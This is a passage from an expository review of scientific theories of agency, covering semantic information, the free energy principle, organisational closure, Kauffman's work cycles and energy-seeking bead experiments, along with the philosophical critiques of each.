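In their worked model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations and knows which one has food, which amounts to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information. But the agent can eat food at its own location or an adjacent one, so it doesn't need to distinguish the middle three. Grouping them leaves 1.37 bits, or about 60% of what it knew. Losing all the information would reduce its viability by about 22 bits.

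This is *stored* semantic information, which the system has at the start. *Observed* semantic information is what the system picks up over time, as a bacterium does when it keeps sampling the water while swimming towards food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it with transfer entropy, $I(Y_t; X_{t+1} \mid X_t)$, which is how much the environment's current state helps predict the system's next state beyond what the system's current state already predicts. To scramble this information, they leave the starting states unchanged and alter how the system responds to its environment.

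The distinction matters because a thing can have stored semantic information without using it. Suppose the system is either an ice cube in a freezer or a clay pot in a hot oven, with equal probability. Knowing which object it is tells you where it is, so the system has 1 bit of information about its environment. Scrambling that information puts half the ice cubes in the oven. If melted ice can be in 1,024 states, the system's entropy rises from 1 bit to 4, so scrambling lowers its viability by 3 bits. The system's observed semantic information is zero, which is the right result because no one would call an ice cube an agent. Unfortunately, it is also zero for a bird that survives the winter on memory alone, unless the chosen period starts before the bird learned where the food was.

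### Searching for agents

So far a scientist has chosen the system, the timescale and the starting probabilities. In Section VI of their paper, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest basing these choices on the physics instead. One could calculate semantic information for every division of the world into system and environment, at every timescale, and keep the combinations with the highest values. A search through a simulated forest might then pick out birds over a season, even if no one had specified birds in advance. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) contains a similar proposal, in which the search also covers which information to scramble.

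Kolchinsky and Wolpert left the search itself for future work. Trying every division is infeasible for a large system. If each of 300 parts can be either inside or outside the system, there are $2^{300}$ possibilities, or about $10^{90}$. They also left open which measure to maximise. This choice matters because the value of information depends on how many states a dead body can occupy, and so grows with the size of the body. By the estimate for *E. coli*, a bit that saves half the cells would have a value of about 23 million bits. An elephant would score far higher than a mouse with the same memory. The amount of semantic information doesn't have this problem, since both animals would need the same one bit.

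### A forager with a bad sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager. The forager moves across a square field at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager goes straight until it detects food within a distance $R$, then turns towards the food and eats it when it comes within a shorter distance $r$. It dies when its fuel runs out. The paper measures viability by the forager's expected lifetime instead of by negative entropy.

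Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. With noise $\eta$, the forager's heading is off by a random angle of up to $\pi\eta$ in either direction, and each detection supplies $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits. They started the forager with half a tank of fuel and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

The resulting curve has a plateau. A forager with a very accurate sensor can lose a lot of information and live almost as long. Past a certain point its lifetime drops sharply, and every further bit lost shortens it. Sowinski and colleagues call that point the semantic threshold. Its position follows from geometry. From a distance $R$, a target of radius $r$ covers an angle of $\sin^{-1}(r/R)$ on either side of its centre, so the forager can be wrong by that much and still hit it. The threshold is therefore

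$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{\sin^{-1}(r/R)} \text{ bits per detection}.$$

A forager that senses food twice as far away as it can reach needs about 2.6 bits, and one that senses food ten times as far away needs about 5. The formula doesn't include the forager's speed or metabolism. An extra bit helps most near the threshold. Far below it, a slightly better sensor makes little difference because the forager still misses most of its targets.

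The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the speed, used other percentiles of the lifetime instead of the average, or replaced the straight-line search with three kinds of wandering. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one set-up, though all these foragers head straight for food once they detect it.

In a rich enough field, a blind forager finds food by chance faster than it burns fuel and effectively lives for ever, so information has no effect on its survival. If semantic information measures agency, the same forager with the same sensor is an agent in a poor field but not in a rich one. This result is odd for a definition of agents but reasonable for a measure of how much an agent currently depends on what it knows.

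The original definition also needs loosening because the plateau slopes very slightly. Even a small error sends the forager on a small detour, so strictly speaking every bit counts, and a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which simulates a bacterium following nutrients, avoids this problem by counting the information needed to reach nearly maximum viability. In the harshest environment, the bacterium's viability rose roughly linearly with the information it received. In richer environments, the curve was S-shaped.

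Other researchers have applied the theory at very different scales. In *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), the agent is a planet's entire biosphere, and viability is the expected share of the habitable area that it occupies. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) reports similar thresholds in this biosphere model and in networks of coupled oscillators, where they depend on how the network is connected. It also proposes a laboratory test with self-copying molecules in a flow reactor, under light that switches between weak and strong. If the mixture of molecules retains a trace of the previous light, and that light helps to predict the next, this memory should speed up copying. So far, nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers know every variable and can scramble any of them.

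### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a more ambitious theory of how systems persist. According to Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, it began as a theory of the brain, and its supporters later extended it to explain how all organisms resist disorder. Penguin Random House's catalogue page for *A Drive to Survive*, a book critical of the theory, describes the theory's central claim as a single imperative, that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive.

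The argument starts with the Markov blanket, the boundary between a system's internal and external states. Anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. In a cell, the blanket might consist of receptors, which the outside affects, and the parts that move the cell or secrete chemicals, which affect the outside. Without such a boundary, it would be hard to say in what sense a system was a separate thing.

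A system that persists keeps returning to a small set of its possible states. Fish are nearly always in water, and human bodies are nearly always close to 37 °C. Surprisal measures how improbable a sensory state $s$ is. It equals $-\log p(s)$, where $p$ describes how often a system of that kind is in each state. A state that occurs 99% of the time has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, and one that occurs 1% of the time has about 6.6 bits. Averaged over a long period, surprisal equals entropy, so a system that avoids surprising states also keeps its entropy low. Low entropy is very close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of viability.

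An organism can't calculate surprisal directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. It can reduce variational free energy instead:

$$F = -\log p(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid s)\big] \;\ge\; -\log p(s).$$

The internal states encode $q(x)$, an estimate of the outside world $x$. The second term, which is never negative, measures how far $q(x)$ is from the best estimate given $s$. Perception reduces the second term by improving the estimate. Action reduces the first term by changing what the organism senses, as when someone who feels cold shuts the window.

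Friston's variational free energy is a statistical quantity, distinct from the thermodynamic free energy in food. It got its name because it can be written as an average "energy" minus an entropy, like the $U - TS$ of thermodynamics. But this "energy" is the negative logarithm of a probability, so variational free energy is measured in bits rather than joules. It involves no temperature and cannot power anything. A charged battery has plenty of thermodynamic free energy, but it has variational free energy only relative to some statistical model.

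At its strongest, the principle explains a lot from two assumptions. If something has a boundary and lasts, its inside will behave as if it were estimating the outside and acting to stay in its usual states. Perception and action, which other theories treat separately, reduce the same quantity. The goal is the set of states that things of this kind occupy, so no designer or scientist has to supply it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, by comparison, can show that a bird uses its memory but doesn't explain how.

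### Pendulums and power grids

In her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) argued that the principle reduces an organism's autonomy to stability under disturbance, which pendulums also have. After a push, a pendulum returns to its most probable position. If that makes it an agent with a goal, then agents are everywhere, a view she calls "mathematically-motivated animism". If talk of goals is only a convenient way to describe the pendulum, the principle gives no reason to think it is anything more when applied to people.

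Supporters could answer with *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), in which Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues distinguished systems that merely synchronize with their surroundings, such as coupled pendulums, from those that adapt. An adaptive system models the future and chooses among possible actions by their expected results.

Nave's main example, the control centre for Britain's electricity grid, is a harder case. From a basement near Reading, it keeps the network at 400 kilovolts by changing prices and calling on reserves. It has a model and looks ahead, using AI to forecast demand and the weather. It even depends on its own success, because its backup generators would stop after a long enough blackout. But its chips and wires would still be there, and it could start again once someone restored the power, whereas a bacterium without energy falls apart. For Nave, only a system whose own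 structure depends on its activity has its existence as a goal.

A test based on looking ahead therefore counts the bacterium as an agent and excludes the pendulum, but it also counts the control centre as an agent. Someone who thinks agency means modelling and planning can accept this, but someone who thinks an agent must have something at stake can't. The mathematics of the free energy principle doesn't settle this disagreement, because a stable probability distribution doesn't show what would happen to a system's parts if its activity stopped.

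Nave's second objection is that an organism has no fixed set of usual states. It replaces its material and develops new ways of behaving that nobody could have listed in advance, so no unchanging equation can specify the states it has to stay in. A caterpillar that kept to its expected states would never become a butterfly. A supporter could reply that an insect's expected path includes the change. This works for metamorphosis, because every butterfly goes through it, but less well for new ways of living, such as those of the first animals on land. The model can include those states only after animals have survived in them, and by then the claim that organisms keep to their expected states no longer predicts anything.

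Two other responses concern how literally to take the theory. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson argued in *The literalist fallacy and the free energy principle* that a model can describe something real without matching it in every detail, so idealisation alone doesn't make the principle a mere tool. That is true, but Nave objects that the principle leaves out the difference it was supposed to explain. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that agents are systems that gather evidence for their own existence through internal representations. In May 2026, ISPSM's *Double book symposium* paired his book with Nave's as opposite answers to whether the principle can help us understand what sort of beings we are.

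### A pattern that contains its own regulator

*Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency*, a preprint from July 2026, tries to separate agents from things that merely persist. In its account, a pattern that stays within bounds despite disturbances needs a regulator, a structure inside or outside the pattern that absorbs, cancels or exports the effects of those disturbances. The pattern is an agent only if the regulator is inside it. If the regulator's objective is also the pattern's own persistence, the pattern is "telehomeostatic". A greenhouse tomato that stays warm because a gardener adjusts the heating has a regulator outside it, while a mammal that shivers has one inside.

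Regulation of this kind uses energy. A regulator of a large object responds to coarse features, such as temperature, that many different arrangements of atoms share. It discards the differences between these arrangements, which necessarily gives off heat. An isolated atom persists without using energy, and on this account it isn't an agent.

The preprint's claim that a regulator carries a model of its world rests on a theorem. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but critics found their definitions loose. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, restated the idea using the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given record. Record some output of the world with the regulator on and again with it off. If the regulator works, the first record is simpler, and $\Delta$ is the number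 of bits by which its shortest program is shorter. Let $M$ be the information that the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ share, meaning the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. Then the probability of any particular pair, given the regulated record $x$, satisfies

$$P(W, R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{\,M - \Delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Every bit by which $M$ falls short of $\Delta$ halves the bound, so a regulator that greatly simplifies its world probably shares a lot of information with it.

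The theorem's conclusion is only probable, and the probabilities assume that simple programs are more likely than complicated ones, before anyone looks at how real regulators work. A "regulator" that only holds down a noisy machine's off switch makes the output much simpler, so $\Delta$ is large, yet it can share almost no information with the machine because it contains almost none. The theorem makes such pairs unlikely but doesn't rule them out, and off switches are common. In *Pattern, Persist*, an essay on the same theory, Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) go further and write that "to persist is to predict". The theorem doesn't support this, because shared information in Ruffini's sense need not involve any prediction. They also say that a thermostat has a model and treat agency as a matter of degree, so a thermostat and a cell differ in how much their models cover and how much they can learn.

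The amount of information a regulator receives is a poor guide to how well it uses it. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, proved that a simple controller needs a minimum flow of information to succeed if its challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and can't affect the output by another route. But they also constructed controllers with identical information flows and opposite results. A thermostat that turns on the heating when the room is cold passes on exactly one bit, and so does one that turns it on when the room is hot, so one can tell them apart only by specifying what counts as success.

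### How much depends on the observer

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory defines success as viability, and they stress that the scientist chooses how to measure it. Kolchinsky also co-wrote two papers that treat viability as coming from the system itself. Sowinski and colleagues call it "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues describe it as emerging from the system's own dynamics. These researchers and others have measured viability by negative entropy, expected lifetime and the share of a planet that life occupies. Each measure is sensible for its own system, but researchers chose it rather than deriving it from the system's dynamics.

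The bird shows how much the choices matter. The bird, its memory and its food are the same in every row of this table.

| Choice | Value of the remembered bit |
|---|---|
| One winter, 1,024 dead states | 6 bits |
| One winter, about a million ($2^{20}$) dead states | 11 bits |
| One winter, all dead birds in one state | 1 bit |
| One hour, before the bird needs to eat | 0 |
| A century, when the bird is dead either way | 0 |
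| System includes both bird and forest | 0, as the food is no longer outside |
| Viability as the probability of survival | 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Negative entropy can also fail to distinguish living systems from dead ones. If scrambling killed every bird and all dead birds counted as one state, the entropy would be 0, the same as if they had all lived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system is alive, or even that it is still the same kind of thing, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. The probability of being in a living state avoids this problem, but it requires specifying which states are living, which nobody can do for even a single bacterium. Distance from equilibrium is another alternative, but it is undefined for a system in contact with both a hot and a cold body, such as a convection cell, because that system has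 no equilibrium state.

Choosing a timescale causes a similar problem. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), which applies the theory to medicine, notes that the result depends strictly on when one calculates it. Friston's principle also needs a timescale, because a person's most probable state is alive and warm over a lifetime but dead over a thousand years.

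Markov blankets don't remove the choice of boundary either. In a row of five parts that each affect only their neighbours, the second and fourth form a blanket around the third, but the first and fourth also form one around the second and third. Someone has to decide which of the many blankets encloses a thing. The regulator account has the same weakness. If the boundary is drawn around the air in a heated room, the thermostat is outside it, so the air isn't an agent, but the boundary could also be drawn around the house, which contains its own regulator.

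Some dependence on choices is harmless, just as a car's speed is physical even though it depends on what one measures it against. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also argue, fairly, that viability is less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because a viability function has to apply to any physical system and because almost any other goal requires staying in existence. The difficulty comes when reasonable choices lead to different conclusions about whether something is an agent. Sowinski and colleagues found that their threshold barely changed when they varied the details of viability, but they always drew the boundary around the forager. LuValle and colleagues name stability across plausible boundaries as a test for future work. A bird would probably pass, since including a few nearby twigs in the system would hardly change the value of its memory. The heated house might not, because leaving out one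 small box on the wall changes whether it counts as an agent.

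## Agents as systems that produce and maintain themselves

A living cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it ends, as they would with a heated house. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based their definition of life as self-production on this fact, and they called systems that make their own components autopoietic. A cell makes its own machinery, while a car factory makes cars and gets its machines from other factories.

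Later philosophers and biologists used this theory to argue that an agent must make the parts and the boundary that keep it going. Persistence alone can't be enough for agency, since rocks also persist.

### Organisational closure

A cell's enzymes speed up reactions that would otherwise be too slow to keep it alive. Those reactions, its metabolism, supply the energy and raw materials for new enzymes, as well as the fatty molecules that form the membrane. The membrane stops the enzymes and their ingredients from drifting apart. If the enzymes, the metabolism or the membrane fails, the other two deteriorate.

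Enzymes and membranes are constraints, meaning structures that channel a process without being used up by it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define organisational closure as the condition in which a system's processes produce and maintain the constraints that channel them. Closure applies only to constraints, so the system still takes in food and expels waste. Each constraint has two timescales. An enzyme may catalyse thousands of reactions a second and last for days, so it outlasts each reaction but not the cell, which has to keep replacing it.

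The philosopher Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, reduces this to a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, with three reactions:

$$A \to B + W, \qquad B \to C + M, \qquad C + F \to 2A.$$

$F$ is food, $W$ is waste and $M$ is a molecule that assembles into membrane. Adding the reactions together cancels $B$ and $C$ and leaves

$$A + F \to 2A + W + M.$$

Each turn of the loop takes in one food molecule, converts one $A$ into two, and releases one piece of waste and one piece of membrane. If, on average, one of the two $A$s breaks down or leaks out, the amount of $A$ stays constant, which is the same threshold as for neutrons in a chain reaction. The protocell also needs $M$ to form fast enough to replace decaying membrane, and food to enter slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst but quickly enough that the loop doesn't stop.

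A chemist could check for closure by preventing $M$ from forming. If the loop depends on its membrane, the ingredients should drift apart and the reactions should stop, however much food is available. If the reactions continue in a test tube without $M$, the glass is holding the ingredients together instead, so the chemist has supplied the constraint.

Barandiaran explains why to start with chemistry rather than with a convection cell, which also helps to sustain itself. Every water molecule in a convection cell contributes in the same way, so the pattern has no parts with different jobs. The cell also can't do anything about the heat and the pan, which come from outside. By contrast, molecules in a chemical network have different shapes and can do different jobs. If a chance collision makes a molecule that speeds up the reactions leading to it, the network will make more of that molecule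 and so acquire a new part.

Like Simon's charcoal, $F$ is a resource only for a system with the chemistry to use it, in this case to make $A$ and $M$. Kokotajlo's loops spread to acquire more resources, but a protocell that replaces its parts has organisational closure even if it never grows.

### Kauffman's work cycle

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) asked what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf. He started with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. People naturally say that it is going to get food, but physics describes only events, not actions. Kauffman answered that such a system must be able to reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

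His model for a work cycle is an ideal heat engine, a cylinder of gas that moves between a hot body and a cold one. The cycle has four steps:

1. The cylinder touches the hot body. The gas takes in heat, expands and pushes the piston.
2. The cylinder touches neither body. The gas keeps expanding and cools.
3. The cylinder touches the cold body. Something pushes the piston back, and the gas gives off heat as it contracts.
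4. The cylinder again touches neither body. Further compression heats the gas to its starting temperature.

An ideal engine that takes 100 joules of heat from a body at 400 K turns 25 joules into work and passes 75 to a body at 300 K. A copper bar between the same two bodies would conduct the heat and do no work.

The cycle links the expansion, which happens by itself, to the compression, which doesn't. It also needs something to move the cylinder at the right moments, such as the person with a handle in Kauffman's drawing or the gears in a real engine. He thought physics had good theories of matter, energy, entropy and information but no theory of this kind of organisation.

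Kauffman then designed a molecular version, in which a strand of DNA six letters long lines up two three-letter pieces and joins them into another six-letter strand. Günter von Kiedrowski had already made this part work in the laboratory in 1986. Left alone, the reaction stops at equilibrium, with a fixed ratio of long strands to short ones. To push it further, Kauffman added a fuel molecule, pyrophosphate, which releases free energy when it splits into two phosphates. Light then provides the energy to rejoin the phosphates.

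The molecules themselves control the timing of the reactions. Phosphate activates the strand-making reaction, so that reaction starts slowly and then speeds up sharply. Pyrophosphate blocks the enzyme that rebuilds it, so rebuilding starts only when most of the pyrophosphate has been used up. Kauffman and his colleagues modelled the system with equations, and the model behaved as he had described. A laboratory test would have to combine the copying strand with the chemical motor. Long strands should build up beyond their equilibrium ratio in the light and return to it in the dark.

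### Work needs constraints, and constraints need work

The molecules of a hot gas move in every direction. A cylinder and piston turn some of this motion into movement along a single line, which can lift a weight. If the cylinder bursts, the gas still expands but lifts nothing. Kauffman therefore adopts the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as a constrained release of energy into a few kinds of motion.

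But making the cylinder and putting the piston in it also took work. Work needs constraints, and making constraints usually takes work. Kauffman says "usually" because some structures form as a system falls to a lower energy. For example, a cell does work to make membrane molecules, but these then assemble into a membrane by themselves.

People build the constraints that direct an engine's energy into work, whereas a cell does work to build its own. In Kauffman's example, two molecules could react in three different ways, and the cell has done work to build an enzyme that speeds up only one of these reactions. A product of that reaction drifts to a channel in the membrane and opens it, which lets in ions that can drive further work or help build more constraints. The process continues until the cell has built a rough copy of itself.

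This explains more than the short definition. "Reproduces and performs a work cycle" doesn't require the work to go into the reproduction, although it does in every example Kauffman gives. The requirement to reproduce is also questionable, because a mature nerve cell doesn't divide but does a great deal of work to stay alive. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman says his definition fits all free-living cells, "excepting weird special cases".

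In *What must a physical system be to be able to act?*, a short piece reprinted by KurzweilAI in 2002, Kauffman writes, "But of course I'm not sure of my answer", and asks whether there is a better definition. *Propagating Organization* (Kauffman, Logan and colleagues, 2006) reports a longer version that he had worked out with Philip Clayton. It adds a boundary around the agent, an ability to tell food from poison, and at least one choice of action, such as whether to flee.

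These additions partly answer an obvious objection, that Kauffman had defined life and called it agency. He half agreed, saying he might have "stumbled on an adequate definition of life", though he didn't insist on it. Reproduction and metabolism are standard marks of life, but neither involves doing one thing when the system could have done another. Telling food from poison and then approaching or fleeing is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by acting.

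### Three conditions for agency

The best-known definition in this tradition leaves out reproduction. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin with a description they expect few people to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They derive three conditions for agency from this description.

To be an individual, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because its processes sustain one another and make its boundary.

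Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of the interaction. One might look for whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers. One might look for whichever side's changes come first statistically, but someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker test, which is that the agent changes the terms of the interaction:

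$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S).$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other under a set of conditions $Q$. The third equation makes the relationship asymmetric, because for some period $T$ the agent's state changes $p$, which is part of $Q$. The diver's leg muscles do this at the edge of the cliff when they replace solid ground with free fall, after which gravity causes nearly all of the motion.

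Normativity requires the interaction to serve a norm that comes from the system itself, so that the interaction can succeed or fail by that norm. Parkinson's tremors start inside the body but don't meet this condition, because they aren't aimed at anything. Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions to a set of cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves its own norm? | Agent? |
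|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column applies only to the interaction in each row. A person with a tremor is still an agent when crossing the room, and so is the kitten when it crawls towards its mother.

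The full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the others. The network also changes its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its processes. A protocell that merely lets water in doesn't qualify, even if the water benefits it. A protocell that pumps out ions, and so avoids swelling and bursting, is a minimal case, and an organism that swims towards food is a clearer one.

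Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the conditions are hard to measure. The modeller often has to decide whether something counts as a changed condition $p$ or as another part of the state $S$. Ideally, someone could find the agents in a set of unlabelled variables by applying the definition almost automatically, but the definition is far from allowing that.

It is similarly hard to say where an individual ends. A beaver depends on its dam, and the dam falls apart unless the beaver repairs it, so the dam seems to be part of the beaver by the test of mutual dependence. The three researchers leave open whether features of the environment that depend on an agent belong to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's approach needed a scientist to choose the boundary, and mutual dependence narrows that choice but doesn't always settle it.

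Barandiaran kept the three conditions in 2025 and added an argument that agents need their own kind of explanation. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it can send millions of people to another country. Pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. This disproportion can't distinguish agents from other systems, because a spark in a gunpowder store also releases far more energy than it carries. His argument about selection is better. A sieve is a better explanation of which grains pass through it than the path of each grain is. An organism similarly selects among the small fluctuations inside it, but it also produces its own "sieve".

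### From precariousness to norms

Barandiaran and colleagues use precariousness to explain how a bag of chemicals such as a protocell can fail at something, even though a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A protocell is precarious because its parts decay unless its own activity renews them. Some rates of pumping keep it going and others let it burst. It therefore ought to pump at a rate that keeps it going, whether or not it does, and this standard comes from its own continued existence rather than from an observer.

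Precariousness alone doesn't establish that a system ought to do what keeps it going. "The protocell will burst unless it pumps out ions" is a fact of the same kind as "the bridge will fall unless the bolts hold". Each states what has to happen if the thing is to last. Concluding that the protocell ought to pump requires the further assumption that its lasting is a goal. A flame will go out unless it draws in oxygen, but few people conclude that it ought to. This is one reason writers such as Mark Bickhard and Terrence Deacon contrast organisms with flames.

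Closure narrows the gap between "is" and "ought". If each part exists only because the whole keeps going, then continued existence is a natural standard for judging the parts, one that nobody had to choose. That standard lets us say that a pump is malfunctioning, but not that the protocell has a reason to fix it. Kauffman acknowledged that he crossed the gap by definition. He suspected that his definition gives the minimum physical conditions under which talk of action and value becomes natural. That is a claim about when people find such talk useful, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that chemistry creates obligations.

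In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the philosopher Fulda argues that the tradition looks at how survival depends on behavior when it should look at how behavior depends on goals. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, its turns depend on its goal, so if the gazelle had gone left, the cheetah would have gone left too. Knowing that the cheetah needs food to survive doesn't reveal this pattern. Survival may not even depend on a particular behavior, because organisms often have several ways to reach the same end. A bacterium with two ways of taking in sugar doesn't need either one in particular, yet each serves the goal of feeding.

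This objection is stronger against the account of norms than against the 2009 definition as a whole. That definition also requires the system to regulate its exchanges, and a system that does so will act differently in different circumstances.

Fulda also points out that organisms often fail without dying. A frog that misses a fly has failed, but it will probably live to try again. If the norm is to stay in existence, the frog has met it. Barandiaran and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They allow norms to come in degrees and say that an action can correct an imbalance that poses no direct threat to life. They also allow self-sustaining networks other than the body, such as habits.

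Appealing to habits helps the theory with some difficult cases but creates another problem. Smoking harms the smoker's body but sustains the habit of smoking, which would fade if the person stopped. Lighting a cigarette can therefore violate the body's norm while meeting the habit's. The theory doesn't specify which norm is the person's own, so it doesn't settle whether the person ought to smoke.

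Fulda would have biologists first identify agents by how flexibly and persistently they reach their goals, then use organisational closure to explain how a physical system can do this. Self-production would then explain how organisms come to be agents, but would not be part of the definition of "agent".

### Anticipation

In June 2026 López-Díaz and Gershenson proposed separating four things that earlier accounts tend to run together.

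| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints it depends on, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | An ordered flow whose constraints come from outside |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states in which it can go on existing | Settling into equilibrium, or pursuing a target that a designer chose |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with the environment in light of possible futures, using structures it maintains itself | Feedback with fixed sensors and a fixed target |
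| Open-endedness | Develops new things to sense, do or count as success | Tuning itself within a fixed set of options |

These distinctions come from taking a formal model of a cell and removing one piece at a time. Without its means of sensing and responding, the model cell still rebuilds itself but can't adjust how it interacts with its surroundings, so it is autonomous without being an agent. Removing enough to break the loop leaves a system that can carry traces of its past but can't maintain itself. Systems don't all gain these abilities in the same order. A virus, for example, has instructions for copying itself but relies on a host cell to carry them out.

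These conditions are the clearest answer so far to the complaint that the theory describes life rather than agency. Under them, something could be alive in the sense of rebuilding itself and still not be an agent. They also allow for artificial agents, since they don't require any particular material.

López-Díaz and Gershenson are less fair to the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they group with accounts that equate agency with robust goal-seeking or self-stabilisation. They object that returning to a stable state is too weak a criterion, since flames and thermostats can do it. But the 2009 definition requires a network of processes that sustain one another, which a thermostat lacks. The two accounts actually differ over anticipation.

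A bacterium swims in a straight line for longer when the concentration of food has been rising. It uses the last few seconds as a guide to the next few, which could count as anticipation or as ordinary feedback. *A Matter of Time* supports both readings. It classes a self-producing cell that can sense, respond and revise the link between sensing and responding as having "robust primitive agency", and it argues that any closed organisation already ties its present state to its future survival. On that reading, nearly every cell that senses anything anticipates, so requiring anticipation changes little, but the paper's proposed test is much stricter.

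The test has two parts. A researcher first tries to predict how well the organism will survive from its surroundings and its immediate reactions, which gives an error $\mathcal{L}_0$. Adding some internal variable to the prediction gives a new error $\mathcal{L}_1$, and the gain is

$$G_{\text{pred}} = \mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}_1.$$

The researcher then disrupts the internal variable and measures $G_{\text{int}}$, the resulting loss of behaviour that would have helped the organism survive. A control group loses the same amount of energy and suffers the same general damage, but its variable is left intact. Both numbers have to be positive. A variable may be a by-product if it predicts survival but disrupting it makes no difference, or part of ordinary feedback if disrupting it makes a difference but it predicts nothing.

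The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a large single cell that finds food without nerves, is a good test subject. Waves of calcium inside it seem to coordinate its movements. If it anticipates, disrupting the calcium should impair its adaptive behaviour even when it can still follow a trail of food, and should impair it more than equivalent damage elsewhere. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest synthetic polymer bubbles as a comparison. These grow and reproduce when light drives their chemistry, but they have no known means of anticipation, so a test that ranks them as strong agents must be too lenient.

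### Testing for closure

The same paper sets out a procedure for testing closure, partly to answer James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne's complaint that biological agency lacks a proper research programme. Researchers first specify what they want to explain and where they think the system's boundary lies. They then identify the constraints, map which processes maintain each one, and disrupt them one at a time. It is evidence for closure if the system repairs or replaces what they disrupted, and evidence against it if a host or the experimenter has to supply the replacement. Finally, they repeat the procedure with other plausible boundaries and timescales.

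One proposed measure concentrates on "interpreters", parts such as receptors that turn a signal into a response:

$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, a_i\, b_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

The weight $W_i$ is how much interpreter $i$ matters to the system's viability. $a_i$ is 1 if the system maintains that interpreter itself and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is 1 if disrupting the interpreter breaks the link between signal and response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a parasite has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and its host maintains only the last one. The parasite scores 0.8, but it would score 0.5 if the host maintained only the first one instead.

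The weights depend on viability, so they require the same choices of timescale and measure that are a problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory. López-Díaz and Gershenson say their measures are preliminary and no single one is sufficient. For closure, they prefer to report the evidence for each constraint separately rather than add it up.

A looser test of closure is sensible, because hardly anything passes a strict one. Two human enzymes can't work without vitamin B12, which only certain microbes make. People therefore depend on constraints they can't build entirely by themselves, so a rule that demanded complete closure would exclude people. A looser rule has to specify how much outside help an agent may have, and nobody in this tradition has yet given a figure.

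## Energy-seeking behaviour in non-living matter

A hungry animal searches for food, but a convection cell can't search for heat. Some researchers see this as a difference of degree. They regard organisms as very complex dissipative structures and think matter could seek energy before life existed. In *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) supported this view with an experiment in which metal beads joined into a tree that moved to where it could draw more electric current.

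### Beads in oil

A Petri dish 15 centimetres across holds 60 millilitres of thick oil and between 10 and 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres wide. An earthed metal ring sits in the oil, and an electrode hangs about 4 centimetres above the surface. The researchers apply 15 to 30 kilovolts, but only 25 to 100 microamps flow, so the oil's temperature changes by less than 0.1 K.

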